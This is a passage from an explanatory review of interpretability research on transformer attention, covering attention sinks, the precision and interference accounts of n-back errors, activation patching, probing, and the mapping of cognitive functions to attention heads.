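Sinks probably arise because the softmax makes the weights add up to 1, so a head has to put its attention somewhere even when it has nothing useful to retrieve. The first token is a convenient place because its value vector is very short, so a large weight on it adds little to the residual stream. Gu and colleagues also trained models of up to 1 billion parameters with sigmoid attention, which doesn't require the weights to add up to a fixed total, and found no sinks.

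One head in Gemma 7B shows how a sink works. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to the first token, which means it does almost nothing. Barbero and colleagues argue that this is useful because it stops a deep network from blending its tokens together. They found that the effects of changing one word in a prompt spread much further through Gemma's representations when they also removed the marker that normally starts the text.

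Sinks can distort attention entropy. A hypothetical head that gives 80% of its attention to the first token and divides the rest equally among 20 letters would have an entropy of 1.59 bits, about the same as a head that divides all its attention equally among three letters. The first head would look focused even though it doesn't distinguish between the letters. If the sink weakens on harder trials, entropy will rise even if the head still divides its remaining attention equally among the letters.

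A sink can also produce a false peak at one distance. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) found that attention in several small models fell steeply over the first 40 to 50 tokens of distance and then levelled off. At exactly 100 tokens, however, attention in LLaMA-3.2-1B jumped to more than three and a half times its level at 5 tokens. Their sampling scheme had placed the start of the text at that distance, so they excluded that data point. An n-back study has the same problem if the test letters open the input, because the first letter is then both the sink and a target.

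The start marker needs checking because some software adds it automatically and some doesn't. Barbero and colleagues trained small models in which the marker always came first. With the marker present, 91% of heads had sinks, but without it almost none did, and the models predicted text much worse. However, *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) notes that models without a marker also form a sink by directing attention to the first position.

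Sinks alone don't seem to explain Llama's low MRAT. A head that gives the first token 80% of its attention has at most 20% left for the target, but about 1,360 heads in Llama 3.1 70B fell below that 80% threshold, and strong attention to the target in any one of them would have raised the maximum. Sinks are also common in other model families.

Researchers can leave out the first token and rescale the other weights to add up to 1. This makes the treatment of the letters easier to see, but it can make an idle head look important. A head that gives 99% of its attention to the first token and 0.75% to the target would appear to give the target 75%. Reporting the first token's weight as well is safer. That weight may also be meaningful. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an argument, from work on models that process images and text, that the sink encodes global information that affects what the model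 writes.

### Scaling the weights by what the head passes on

The sink is an extreme case of a general problem. What a head adds to the residual stream depends on the attention weight and on the vector that the weight multiplies. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring both together:

contribution of a position = attention weight × length of its transformed vector

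The transformed vector is what remains after the head has applied its value and output matrices. An invented head shows how much this can change the picture:

| Position | Attention weight | Length of vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | .80 | 0.1 | .08 |
| Target | .15 | 2.0 | .30 |
| Lure | .05 | 2.0 | .10 |

By raw weight, this head mostly ignores the target. By contribution, the target counts for three times as much as anything else.

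Kobayashi and colleagues applied their measure to BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier studies had reported that BERT attends heavily to punctuation and to the special markers that separate passages. These tokens contribute little by the new measure, because their vectors are short. For the separator marker, heads with larger weights tended to have shorter vectors (a rank correlation of −.69), so the two largely cancelled out.

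For ordinary words, that correlation was only −.06. This suggests that raw weights are less misleading for comparing two letters than for comparing a letter with a line break or a start marker. Still, among ordinary words, common ones had shorter vectors than rare ones.

Another test used a German-to-English translation model and compared the results with word pairings made by people. Contributions matched these pairings better than raw weights did, which is good evidence that vector length adds information.

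Length still doesn't capture direction, so two vectors of equal length count equally even if one pushes the answer towards "match" and the other doesn't affect it. For n-back, a researcher could measure how much each contribution shifts the model's preference for "match" over "no match", but this would miss any effect that passes through later layers.

### Averages and single trials

Averaging attention over heads can hide the only head that matters. In the smallest GPT-2, a head that puts 90% of its attention on the target adds only 0.6 percentage points to the average over all 144 heads.

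Averaging over trials hides where attention falls on the errors. Suppose a model answers 80% of trials correctly:

| Invented head | Weight on target, correct trials | Weight on target, errors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | .75 | .05 | .61 |
| B | .61 | .61 | .61 |

Only head A fits the precision account, but both heads would have the same MRAT.

Matches and non-matches also need separate averages. Gong found that a model's important heads usually attended to the target when its letter matched the current one, but much less often when it didn't. A combined average would make the heads seem mediocre at finding the target and hide that they attend to matching letters.

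### Where the precision account came from

Using a model with only one head avoids many of these choices. In *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, Gong and Zhang (2024) trained models from scratch on n-back, each with one layer, one attention head and no feed-forward network. For each level of n, they trained 50 models on 800 sequences of 24 letters and tested them on 200 others.

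Accuracy fell as n rose from 1 to 6. At the start of training, the models spread their attention almost evenly. They then concentrated it on the letter n steps back, and accuracy at each position rose along with the weight on that letter. Attention was more spread out for larger n, as measured by the sum of its entropy at all 24 positions.

Gong and Zhang concluded that spreading attention might be what limits the models' working memory. This explanation is the precision account. They drew on a theory that human working memory is limited by a shortage of attention rather than of storage.

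The evidence fits this account but doesn't rule out others. Accuracy and attention both improve with training, and accuracy and entropy both change with n, so neither correlation shows that one causes the other. The entropy total also includes the first n letters, which have no target, so attention there can spread out without hurting accuracy. There are more of these letters when n is larger.

Gong and Zhang also tried models with two layers or with more heads. Most of these got over 95% right at every level tested, with only slight declines. Gong and Zhang took the declines as a sign that the limit is inherent in transformers, but the high scores could equally mean that the limit mostly disappears in a slightly larger model.

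### Why fixed attention can't detect a match

In 2026, Gong returned to the one-layer design, training 300 new models, 50 for each n from 1 to 6. Average d' fell from 2.67 at 1-back to 2.15 at 6-back. Gong then replaced the models' attention with a fixed split between the current letter and the target. d' dropped to within 0.07 of zero at every n, both in these models and in 420 variants, even though the split sends both relevant letters, and nothing else, to the output.

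The reason is simple arithmetic. In a one-layer model of this kind, the answer depends on a score computed from the weighted average. If the weights are fixed, each letter adds a fixed amount to the score, whatever the other letter is. Suppose r adds 3 as the current letter and 2 as the target, while t adds 1 as the current letter and 0 as the target:

| Current letter | Target | Correct answer | Score |
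|---|---|---|---|
| r | r | match | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| t | t | match | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| r | t | no match | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| t | r | no match | 1 + 2 = 3 |

To answer correctly, the model needs a cut-off with both matches on one side and both non-matches on the other. The two matches would then have a higher or lower total than the two non-matches. But the totals are equal whatever the amounts are (here both are 6), because each pair of rows contains the same four amounts. With 20 letters, matches and non-matches likewise have the same average score, which is why d' is close to zero.

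A feed-forward network after the attention could overcome this limitation. For the scores in the table, it could learn to output "match" for 1 and 5 and "no match" for 3. The models in this experiment had no such network.

### How the one-layer models do the task

The trained models succeed because their attention weights aren't fixed. One part of the score a head gives an earlier letter depends on that letter's position, and another depends on how it compares with the current letter. When the target matches, its score changes, which shifts the weights and changes the average. The model can base its answer on that change. The comparison therefore happens inside the attention weights. When Gong removed the part of the score that depends on the letters, d' fell to almost zero. Removing the part that depends on position had a similar effect, because the models could no longer distinguish the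 target from a repeat elsewhere.

This makes it possible to test two meanings of "good attention". One is how sharply a model separates the target's position from its neighbours, measured by the gap between their scores. In the 1-back models, this gap averaged 4.5 points, so a letter next to the target's position gets about 1% of the weight it would get at the target. The gap rose to 6.7 at 5-back before dropping to 3.6 at 6-back, whereas it should shrink as n grows if a loss of sharpness caused the decline in performance. Across the 300 models, the gap was almost uncorrelated with d' (−.05) and with false alarms on lures (−.03).

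The other meaning is how much the weight on the target changes between matches and non-matches. The size of this change correlated with d' at .62 across models pooled from all six levels of n, so the level itself may account for part of the correlation.

At 1-back, every model attended more to the target when it matched the current letter. At 6-back, only 18% did, and the rest attended less. Either pattern can work, because the model only needs a consistent difference between matches and non-matches. A researcher who looked only for extra attention to matching targets would have concluded that most of the 6-back models weren't doing the task.

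Some of the attention to the other letters, which entropy counts as wasted, evidently helped these models reach their answers too. Gong sharpened the trained attention with a temperature of 0.67, which should have raised d' if the stray attention was harmful, but d' at 1-back fell from 2.70 to 2.20. Keeping only the weights on the current letter and the target reduced it to 0.63.

The softmax limits a one-layer model. Replacing it with sigmoid attention, or letting the head attend only to the highest-scoring positions, improved performance and flattened the decline. But a softmax designed to keep attention from spreading out over long inputs didn't flatten the decline, so that spreading is probably not the main cause.

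Adding a second layer and a residual stream removed the decline. The first layer can copy the target letter into the current position, where the residual stream has kept the current letter. The second layer can then compare the two without weighing them against the rest of the sequence. With learned position codes, d' was between 6.4 and 7.2 at every n, which is close to perfect. In two-layer models with no position codes, or with a simple bias towards nearby letters, d' was between 1.3 and 1.8, since neither lets a single head pick out a letter exactly n steps back.

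The pretrained models Gong studied have 6 to 48 layers, so the one-layer limit doesn't have to apply to them. They could still have trouble locating the target for another reason.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers debated what attention weights can explain well before they gave language models n-back tests. In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace published "Attention is not Explanation", a study of text classifiers in which a recurrent network processed the words and a single attention layer weighted them. The weights often didn't match other measures of which words mattered. Jain and Wallace also often found very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) recounts their argument that, when such alternatives exist, no particular set of weights can count as a useful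 explanation.

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year with "Attention is not not Explanation". They objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately for each text and left the rest of the model alone, although a model learns its attention together with everything else. They therefore trained complete models to make similar predictions with different attention. A much simpler classifier did worse when guided by these models' attention weights than by the original ones, so the original weights had apparently captured something about which words were useful. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding a second explanation doesn't rule out the first.

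Jain and Wallace showed that a prediction doesn't determine the attention weights behind it. Wiegreffe and Pinter were partly answering a different question, and showed that learned weights can still contain useful information. Neither result shows whether a head's attention to the target causes a language model's n-back answers.

Whether attention explains a model's output was still an open question in 2025 and 2026. The 2025 physics paper claims a consensus that attention provides at least *an* explanation, but the 2026 survey warns that attention scores may not identify explanations at all. According to the survey, methods that combine attention with gradients, which measure how much the output responds to small changes, generally work better than attention alone.

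Some researchers check an attention-based explanation by removing the parts of the text that received the most attention. The 2025 study of statute prediction did this with sentences from legal cases. If the prediction changes, the removed sentence probably mattered. But this doesn't test the effect of attention itself, because removing a sentence also removes everything the model could have learned from it.

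Dangal and Shakya raised the attention scores of function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation) in every head and layer of four small language models. At the strongest setting, attention to these tokens rose by 16–24%. Predictions didn't reliably improve in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B, and in OPT-1.3B, losses at longer distances offset gains at short ones. LLaMA-3.2-3B's predictions got worse, though that result comes from only two runs. The researchers had confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of 5 tokens, which makes the lack of improvement at longer distances harder to interpret.

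Dangal and Shakya concluded that average attention mostly describes what a model is doing and doesn't determine how well it does it. They tested how well models recalled a name from earlier in the text. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name above the distractors in 84% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%. This difference fits a link between attention and recall, because attention fell off more steeply with distance in the LLaMA model, though they count it as evidence against one. Their conclusion is better supported by the finding that both models recalled more at longer distances, where average attention was lower. However, the spacing between the facts also changed with distance, so even this evidence is uncertain.

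The intervention also changed every attention head in the same way. If only a few heads matter for a task, changing every head could help in some places and hurt in others, with little overall effect.

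## Testing the link by changing the model

Correlations can't replace an experiment that changes attention. A larger n might both spread out attention and lower d' without either affecting the other. A head can also affect the answer even though its attention barely correlates with the score, if later layers usually compensate when it attends to the wrong tokens. The experiment has to change attention in the right heads, and it needs something to compare the result with.

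To compare the precision account of n-back errors with the interference account, a researcher can keep the letters the same and change the model in five steps:

1. Find the heads that carry the task, using a method that ignores where they attend.
2. Disable those heads to confirm that the model needs them.
3. Change the quantity the hypothesis names. For the precision account, this means sharpening the heads' attention.
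4. Change the rival's quantity. For the interference account, this means removing the content of the other letters.
5. Make changes of the same size to random heads or random parts of the activations, in case any disturbance would have had the same effect.

Gong followed this procedure in an October 2026 preprint, using 15 pretrained models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Seven came from the Pythia family of open research models, four from GPT-2 and four from Qwen2.5.

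### Finding the heads and disabling them

Activation patching takes three runs of the model. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on each prompt, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt again with one component's activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", that component matters for the answer.

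For 2-back, the first sequence might be k, r, t, r, where the final r is a match, and the second k, s, t, r, where it isn't. The researcher measures the model's preference for "match", which is the log probability of "match" minus that of "no match", and computes

share restored = (patched run − second run) / (first run − second run)

If the preference is 2 in the first run, −3 in the second and −1 after patching one head, that head has restored 2 of the 5 points of difference, or 40%. In Gong's models, one head usually had a much larger effect than the others, and it was the same head at every level of n. At 2-back, that head alone restored between 16% and 73% of the difference, depending on the model.

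The choice of second prompt affects which heads seem important. Some researchers add random noise to the key word instead of swapping it. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on GPT-2 with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". With noise, one early head appeared to hurt performance, although earlier work had shown that it helps by signalling that a name has appeared twice. The noise seems to have disrupted the head's normal attention pattern. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping words, which keeps the input ordinary, as Gong's single-letter swap does.

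Patching can also miss heads that matter. Earlier researchers had identified three heads in GPT-2 that copy the right name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda patched heads one at a time and swapped names, only one of the three stood out. So a ranking of heads from patching is a good starting point, but it may be incomplete.

To check the ranking, Gong replaced the outputs of the ten highest-ranked heads with their averages over other trials. This ablation keeps what a head adds on every trial and removes what is specific to one trial. Gong tested 15 models at three levels of n, but excluded two of the 45 combinations because the model's d' was already close to zero. The ablation lowered d' in 42 of the remaining 43, by a median of 0.93. Ablating ten random heads from the same layers had a median effect of 0.00.

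The smallest model, Pythia-70m, is an exception. Ablating ten random heads lowered its d' by 1.08 at 2-back and 1.28 at 3-back, not much less than the 1.71 and 1.49 for the top ten. The model has only 48 heads, so removing any ten does a lot of damage, which makes it hard to tell from this model whether the selected heads are special.

### Where the heads attend on errors

Gong gave the models three solved examples and, to prevent task drift, the correct answers to all earlier letters. For each current letter, Gong averaged the top five heads' attention to the target's line and to the lines just before and after it. Gong counted the heads as on target if their average attention to the target's line was at least as high as their average attention to either neighbouring line.

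On true matches that the models answered correctly, the heads were on target in 88% to 91% of cases. On misses, where the models answered "no match" to a true match, the figures were similar:

| | 2-back | 3-back | 4-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses with attention on target | 84% | 93% | 92% |
| Misses with attention elsewhere | 16% | 7% | 8% |

These figures are medians over 14 models at 2-back and 3-back and 12 at 4-back. They are strong evidence against the precision account of misses, under which attention should be off target when the model misses a match. "On target" is a loose standard, since a head could give 95% of its weight to the first token and still count if the target's line got slightly more of the remaining weight than its neighbours. But because three lines are compared, a head would be on target by chance only about a third of the time.

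Gong also looked for the stage at which the right answer was lost. Gong trained a simple classifier on correct trials to predict the answer from the outputs of the top five heads, then applied it to the misses. On 41% to 57% of misses, attention was on target but the heads' outputs already indicated "no match". On 27% to 43%, the outputs indicated "match" and the later layers lost the answer.

The largest model doesn't fit this pattern, though the medians don't show it. In Qwen2.5-14B, attention was elsewhere on 68% of misses at 2-back and 51% at 3-back, compared with 14% and 45% in Qwen2.5-7B, the next largest. GPT-2 Large, which Gong left out of the medians, was also an exception, at 72% and 54%.

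Attention may really miss the target in the larger Qwen models, as the precision account predicts, or these models may no longer rely mainly on the five chosen heads to produce the answer. The ablation results favour the second explanation, because disabling the top ten heads in Qwen2.5-14B lowered d' by only 0.17 to 0.48. Other heads may be finding the target. Gong warns that the account of individual heads may not hold for models above 14 billion parameters, but these figures already make it doubtful at 14 billion.

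### Attention on lures

In 91% to 96% of the cases where the models wrongly answered "match" to a lure, they paid more attention to a line next to the target's line than to the target's line itself. That neighboring line was typically the one with the lure. This looks like what the precision account predicts.

Gong's explanation is that the heads attend to earlier occurrences of the current letter rather than to a set position, so on a lure trial they attend to the lure. The heads were on target in only about 25% of the non-matches that the models answered correctly, which supports this explanation. Attending to the lure is therefore normal for these heads, and the error comes from treating the lure as a match. To avoid this, the model has to use information about how far back the letter was.

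This explanation is plausible, but if it is right, Gong's summary that the models "find the target but misread it" describes misses better than false alarms. On a lure trial, the heads attend to a matching letter rather than to the item n steps back. This doesn't quite fit the precision account either, in which attention spills over from the target to its neighbours, because the heads may have little preference for the target's position.

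### Information that is present but unused

If the interference account is right about false alarms, the model should contain information about how far back the matching letter appeared but fail to use it. Gong tested this by training linear probes to tell true matches from lures using the residual stream at the current letter. Both kinds of trial contain a repeated letter, so a successful probe must have information about where the earlier copy appeared.

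Gong scored the probes using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen match gets a higher score than a randomly chosen lure. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Gong also applied this measure to the models' own preference for "match".

| Median over 15 models | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of the model's own preference | .63 | .58 |
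| AUC of the probe, at the best depth | 1.00 | .98 |
| False alarms on lures that the probe classified as lures | 95% | 86% |

The probes did best in the middle layers, and the information faded towards the output. The probes were weakest in the GPT-2 family at 3-back, where they classified only 53% to 69% of the false alarms as lures. Some of the information may have been lost in those models.

A probe can find information that a model doesn't use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes amnesic probing, which removes the information a probe relies on and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. In the original 2021 study, a probe's performance did not reliably indicate how much the information mattered for the task.

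Probing and patching results can differ in either direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied transformers that count objects in images. In the middle layers, patching the positions of the objects changed the model's answer, although probes recovered little information about the count. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from those positions, but patching them no longer changed the answer.

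A gap between a probe and a model's answers can also arise at the last step, when the model picks the answer with the highest score. Suppose a model always scores "apple" at 5, and scores "banana" at 4 when banana is correct and 1 when it isn't. It will always answer "apple", even though the score for "banana" shows which answer is correct. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) uses a similar counterexample to show that a probe can beat the chosen answer even when no information was lost before the scores. Gong's comparison mostly avoids this problem because it uses how strongly the model prefers "match", not just its final choice, so a badly placed cut-off can't explain the low AUC.

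Another difference is that the probe learned from many labelled trials that distance separates matches from lures, whereas the model had one sentence of instructions and three solved sequences. The model might represent the distance and still answer "match" to any recent letter, because it hasn't learned from the prompt that distance matters. It would then be failing to use available information, but not necessarily because other letters interfered.

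*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) sets a stricter standard for claiming that a model encodes an answer. It compares models' yes/no answers about cause and effect with a linear readout of their activations. The readout must recover the correct answer, and it must give the opposite answer when a small change to the question reverses the causal direction. Two controls, a sham readout and a random direction, must do no better than chance. The reversal test would also be useful for n-back, where a researcher could move one letter by one position, turning a match into a lure, and check that the readout's answer changes.

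In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap on another task. Their prompts assigned a word to a key ("KEY1 = [apple]"), followed by filler text, a competing key, more filler and a question about the first key. When the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model chose the wrong word, a probe on its final layer recovered the right one 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance.

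With filler stretches of 1,024 tokens, repeating the correct assignment closer to the question raised the model's score from 0 to 399 out of 400. This shows that the model could do the task when it had a nearby copy of the answer. But this repetition changes the prompt, so the result can't identify which internal step failed on the original prompt. To identify that step, a researcher has to change steps inside the model.

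### Sharpening attention and removing content

To test the precision account, Gong sharpened the top three heads with a temperature of 0.67. To test the interference account, Gong removed half of the information about which letter each distractor was. (A distractor here is any earlier item except the target.)

For the removal, Gong averaged the model's activations separately for each of the 20 letters and subtracted the overall mean. The differences between these averages span 19 dimensions of the residual stream, which encode the letter's identity. At every layer, Gong halved the part of each distractor's activation that lay in those dimensions. This made the distractors' letters less distinct but left their positions and the target unchanged.

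| Change to the model | Median change in d' |
|---|---|
| Average out the top ten heads | −0.93 |
| Average out ten random heads from the same layers | 0.00 |
| Sharpen the top three heads (temperature 0.67) | +0.05 |
| Flatten the top three heads (temperature 2, at 2-back and 3-back) | −0.32 |
| Remove half of the distractors' letter content | +0.60 |
| Remove a random set of 19 dimensions from the distractors | −0.03 |
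| Remove the target's letter content (at 2-back and 3-back) | −1.54 |

Sharpening gave a very small but consistent gain across the models, though it lowered d' by 0.30 in GPT-2 at 2-back. The loss from flattening shows that the sharpness of these heads matters, but it already seems close to its best value.

Removing the distractors' letter content raised d' in 42 of the 43 combinations, and the random control suggests that the gain came from removing that content rather than from disturbing the activations. The gain came almost entirely from fewer false alarms. At 2-back and 3-back, the median false-alarm rate fell from .23 to .09, while the hit rate rose only from .81 to .83.

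The effects of the two kinds of intervention varied with model size. Ablating the top heads lowered d' by about 1.6 in the smallest Pythia models but by only about 0.2 in Qwen2.5-14B, so larger models seem to spread the task over more heads. Removing distractor content tended to help larger models more. In Qwen2.5-14B, it raised d' at 3-back from 1.60 to 3.38, well above the model's 2.42 at 2-back without the intervention.

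### Why sharpening might do so little

Gong explains these results with the formula for sensitivity from the earlier comparison of the two accounts, in which sharpening removes only the distractor content that the sharpened heads add:

d' = (S + β) / √(D² + Z²)

As before, let the signal S be 2, the distractors' push β be −0.5, and the distractor noise D and all other noise Z both be 1. Removing a share of the distractors' content shrinks β and D by that share.

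If a head gives 90% of its attention to the target and 10% to one neighbour, a temperature of 0.67 reduces that 10% to about 4%, which removes nearly two thirds of the head's unwanted content. If the three sharpened heads supply a fifth of the model's unwanted content, sharpening them removes about 13% of the total.

| Change | Share of distractor content removed | d' |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.06 |
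| Sharpen three heads | 13% | 1.18 |
| Remove half of the content everywhere | 50% | 1.57 |
| Remove all of it | 100% | 2.00 |

The numbers are invented, but their order matches Gong's results. The same reasoning explains the random control. Even the smallest model's residual stream has 512 dimensions, so 19 dimensions chosen at random capture on average less than 4% of the distractors' letter content, measured by squared length.

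The formula gets the last row wrong. It predicts that complete removal helps more than half removal, but in the real models complete removal raised d' by a median of 0.46, compared with 0.60 for half. Complete removal probably disturbs something else the models need, and Gong doesn't explain what. The formula also assumes that distractor content adds up linearly in the final decision. Gong did not derive the formula from the trained weights, so it shows that the results are consistent with interference, but not that the models work this way.

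### Whether the comparison was fair

Sharpening changed three heads, while the removal acted on every distractor at every layer. The removal was a much broader intervention, so it would not be surprising if it had a larger effect.

Gong also changed the temperature of every head at once, which partly tests whether sharpening three heads gave only a small gain because so few heads were changed. Across 15 models, each tested at 2-back and 3-back, flattening attention gave the best d' in 19 of the 30 cases, no change was best in nine, and sharpening was best in two. The small number of heads therefore doesn't seem to be the only reason for the small gain.

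This reply is incomplete because changing every head also affects heads that have other functions. Sharpening might help the heads that retrieve the target but harm others that combine information from several positions, and the harm could hide the benefit.

Sharpening may also be the wrong test for lure errors. If a head searches by letter, it already attends more to the lure than to the target on a lure trial, and sharpening will widen that gap. A fairer test would move the top heads' attention from the lure to the target without changing the content of either letter. If false alarms then fell sharply, it would show that lure errors depend on where those heads attend. Gong reports no such experiment on the pretrained models.

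Removing distractor content helps the model in a different way. The experimenter has to identify the target in order to spare it, and choosing the right item is much of what makes n-back difficult. For example, suppose a model answers "match" to any recent repeat of the current letter. Blurring every letter except the target hides the repeats that mislead it, so its d' would rise even though it still does not identify which position counts.

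The precision account also predicts some benefit from the removal, because stray attention to a lure causes fewer false alarms when the lure's letter is blurred. The gain of 0.60 is therefore good evidence that the letters at the wrong positions cause false alarms, but weaker evidence about how they do so. Gong presents the removal only as a causal test, because a model doing the task normally would not have this help.

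The main evidence against the precision account is that attention was on target for most misses and sharpening it barely helped. The evidence for interference comes mainly from false alarms, because removing distractor content barely changed the hit rate. Gong reset the cut-off for answering "match" after each change, so the split between hits and false alarms partly depends on the new cut-off. Misses and false alarms may have different causes. Removing distractor content and checking whether the same missed matches become hits would help settle this.

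### Shifting attention to chosen tokens

The study by Dangal and Shakya, in which attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation rose by 16–24%, did move attention to chosen positions. Dangal and Shakya changed the usual softmax by adding a fixed amount δ to the score of every such function token:

weight of position i = exp(score i + δ if i is a function token) / sum of the same quantity over all positions

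This experiment tested whether a verified change in attention leads to a change in behaviour. The models' predictions did not reliably improve. In OPT-1.3B, where the effects were clearest, the measure of how much predictions degrade with distance improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and worsened by up to 1.5 points at longer ones.

The reported 16–24% rise in attention is surprisingly small for the strongest setting, δ = 2. Adding 2 to a token's score multiplies its weight by e², or about 7.4, before the softmax rescales all the weights. Attention to a function token should therefore more than double, unless function tokens already had over two fifths of the total. The reported rise may include tokens whose scores didn't change, because the starting values in this check are almost the same as the average attention to all tokens at that distance. If so, the intervention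 was stronger than it appears, and the lack of improvement would be more convincing at the one distance where attention was checked.

In another experiment, Dangal and Shakya changed the text instead of the weights. At the 80-token distance, inserting commas at likely clause boundaries lowered GPT-2's probability for the correct word by .007, while inserting random content words lowered it by .029. They concluded that function tokens matter because of the information the model computes at those positions, not because of how much attention they receive. They acknowledge that the random words went into random places, so the difference could come from where the insertions were made rather than from the comma.

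Dangal and Shakya found, as Gong did, that changing attention weights had little effect. But they measured ordinary text prediction, and they changed every head instead of only the ones that matter for a task.

### Evidence from other studies

Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) reached the interference explanation six months before Gong's preprint. They found in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* that a two-layer transformer can learn working memory tasks perfectly, but a range of pretrained language models do worse as the memory load grows. The pretrained models' errors were biased towards recent items. Their internal representations mixed several items together, so a model had to suppress the irrelevant ones to recall the right one. Suppressing information about the letters improved performance.

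These findings support interference as the explanation, but a bias towards recent items could also come from imprecise attention. Gong's main addition was to examine attention on the trials the models got wrong.

Gong also repeated Xiong and colleagues' intervention, which removes a single direction from the activations at the positions where the model answers. It raised d' by a median of 0.11 over 28 combinations of model and n, about a fifth of the gain from Gong's own method. This smaller gain may be more realistic, because the intervention doesn't seem to require knowing which letter is the target. Xiong and colleagues saw their largest gains in the weakest models, whereas the gains from Gong's own method grew with model size, so the two methods may remove different kinds of interference.

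Evidence from other tasks is mostly behavioural. *Unable to Forget* (2025) tested models with 0.6 billion to over 600 billion parameters on retrieving information from prompts with varying amounts of interference. Accuracy fell steadily as the logarithm of the amount of interference rose. This suggests that irrelevant items disrupt retrieval in tasks other than n-back and in models much larger than Gong's. But accuracy alone can't show whether the models attended to the wrong item or attended to the right one and misused it.

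Gong's study is a single-author preprint on one task, and all its internal measurements use random letters in one prompt format. Gong had helped to propose the precision account two years earlier, in Gong and Zhang's study of one-layer transformers, so the new study at least does not defend its author's previous position. Replicating it would need few resources, because the models are public and the whole project, including failed runs, used about 51 hours of GPU time and some ordinary computing. The most useful replications would cover larger models, where the choice of heads is least certain, and add the missing experiment of moving attention from the lure to the target.

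## Assigning cognitive functions to attention heads

Gong started from one task and looked for the attention heads responsible for it. Other researchers start from a list of human mental functions, such as retrieval or inference, and look for the heads that perform each one. With a reliable map of functions to heads, a researcher whose model did badly on a memory test would already know which heads to examine. But the map's usefulness depends on accurate labels, and a difference in activity is not enough to show that a "retrieval head" performs retrieval.

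### How Cognitive Mirrors finds its heads

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Mirrors*, drew such a map for six language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They first built a dataset called CogQA. They took 750 questions from five reasoning benchmarks and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, split each one into subquestions and label every subquestion with a cognitive function. After human checks, 570 questions and 3,402 subquestions remained. One of the questions asks for the price of an $80 newspaper subscription after a 45% discount:

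| Subquestion | Answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| What is the normal price? | $80 | Retrieval |
| What is the discount? | 45% | Retrieval |
| How many dollars is the discount? | $36 | Mathematical calculation |
| What is the price after the discount? | $44 | Mathematical calculation |

The other six labels are knowledge recall, semantic understanding, syntactic understanding, logical reasoning, inference, and decision-making. Retrieval here means finding information in the text, while knowledge recall means using facts learned in training.

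Each model then answered the subquestions in order, with the earlier ones and their answers in its prompt. For each answer, the researchers averaged every head's output over the five most informative tokens, which another OpenAI model picked out. They trained a classifier to predict the label from the outputs of all the heads together, and it was right 75% to 85% of the time on subquestions it had not seen. For each function, they ranked the heads by how much each contributed to the classifier's score and kept those above the point where the contributions levelled off. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, this left between 59 heads (for mathematical calculation) and 142 (for logical reasoning) per function.

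The method finds heads whose outputs differ between kinds of subquestion, but that difference could come from the form of the answer. Answers to the maths subquestions are mostly numbers, while answers to the decision-making ones name one of the given options. A head that responds to digits would help the classifier recognise mathematical calculation even if the head did no calculation itself.

### What masking and steering did

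To test the labels, Ma and colleagues masked each function's heads by multiplying their outputs by 0.001, and compared the result with masking the same number of random heads. They counted an answer as unaffected if it stayed close to the original in wording or meaning. Their "accuracy" in this test is therefore the share of answers that survived the masking, whether or not those answers were right. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

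| Function | Unaffected, random heads masked | Unaffected, the function's heads masked |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 84.7% | 8.2% |
| Knowledge recall | 83.8% | 38.4% |
| Semantic understanding | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Mathematical calculation | 83.1% | 66.2% |
| Inference | 70.2% | 52.6% |
| Logical reasoning | 54.7% | 4.7% |
| Decision-making | 90.9% | 4.5% |

The chosen heads clearly matter more than random ones in this model, and for most functions in the other five. The exceptions include Llama 3.2 3B, which kept more of its maths answers with the "maths" heads masked (80.1%) than with random heads masked (69.7%). Some samples also seem small, and Ma and colleagues report no error bars. The decision-making percentages, for example, are all multiples of 1/22, which suggests 22 subquestions.

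Random heads are an easy comparison to beat, because many heads do little on any given task. It is more informative to mask the heads for a different function. Ma and colleagues report this for retrieval and knowledge recall in two models:

| Heads masked | Llama 3.1 8B: retrieval unaffected | Llama 3.1 8B: recall unaffected | Qwen3-8B: retrieval unaffected | Qwen3-8B: recall unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
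| Random | 84.7% | 83.8% | 75.3% | 53.5% |
| Retrieval heads | 8.2% | 33.3% | 38.2% | 57.6% |
| Recall heads | 75.3% | 38.4% | 71.2% | 30.3% |

Qwen3-8B shows what neuropsychologists call a double dissociation. Masking the retrieval heads damaged retrieval and spared recall, and masking the recall heads did the reverse. This is good evidence that the two sets of heads do different things. The Llama result is mixed. On one measure, masking the retrieval heads damaged recall at least as much as masking the recall heads did. On a second measure, answer similarity, masking the recall heads did more damage (56.9 against 72.05, where lower means more damage). Retrieval and recall are also only one of the 28 possible pairs among the eight functions.

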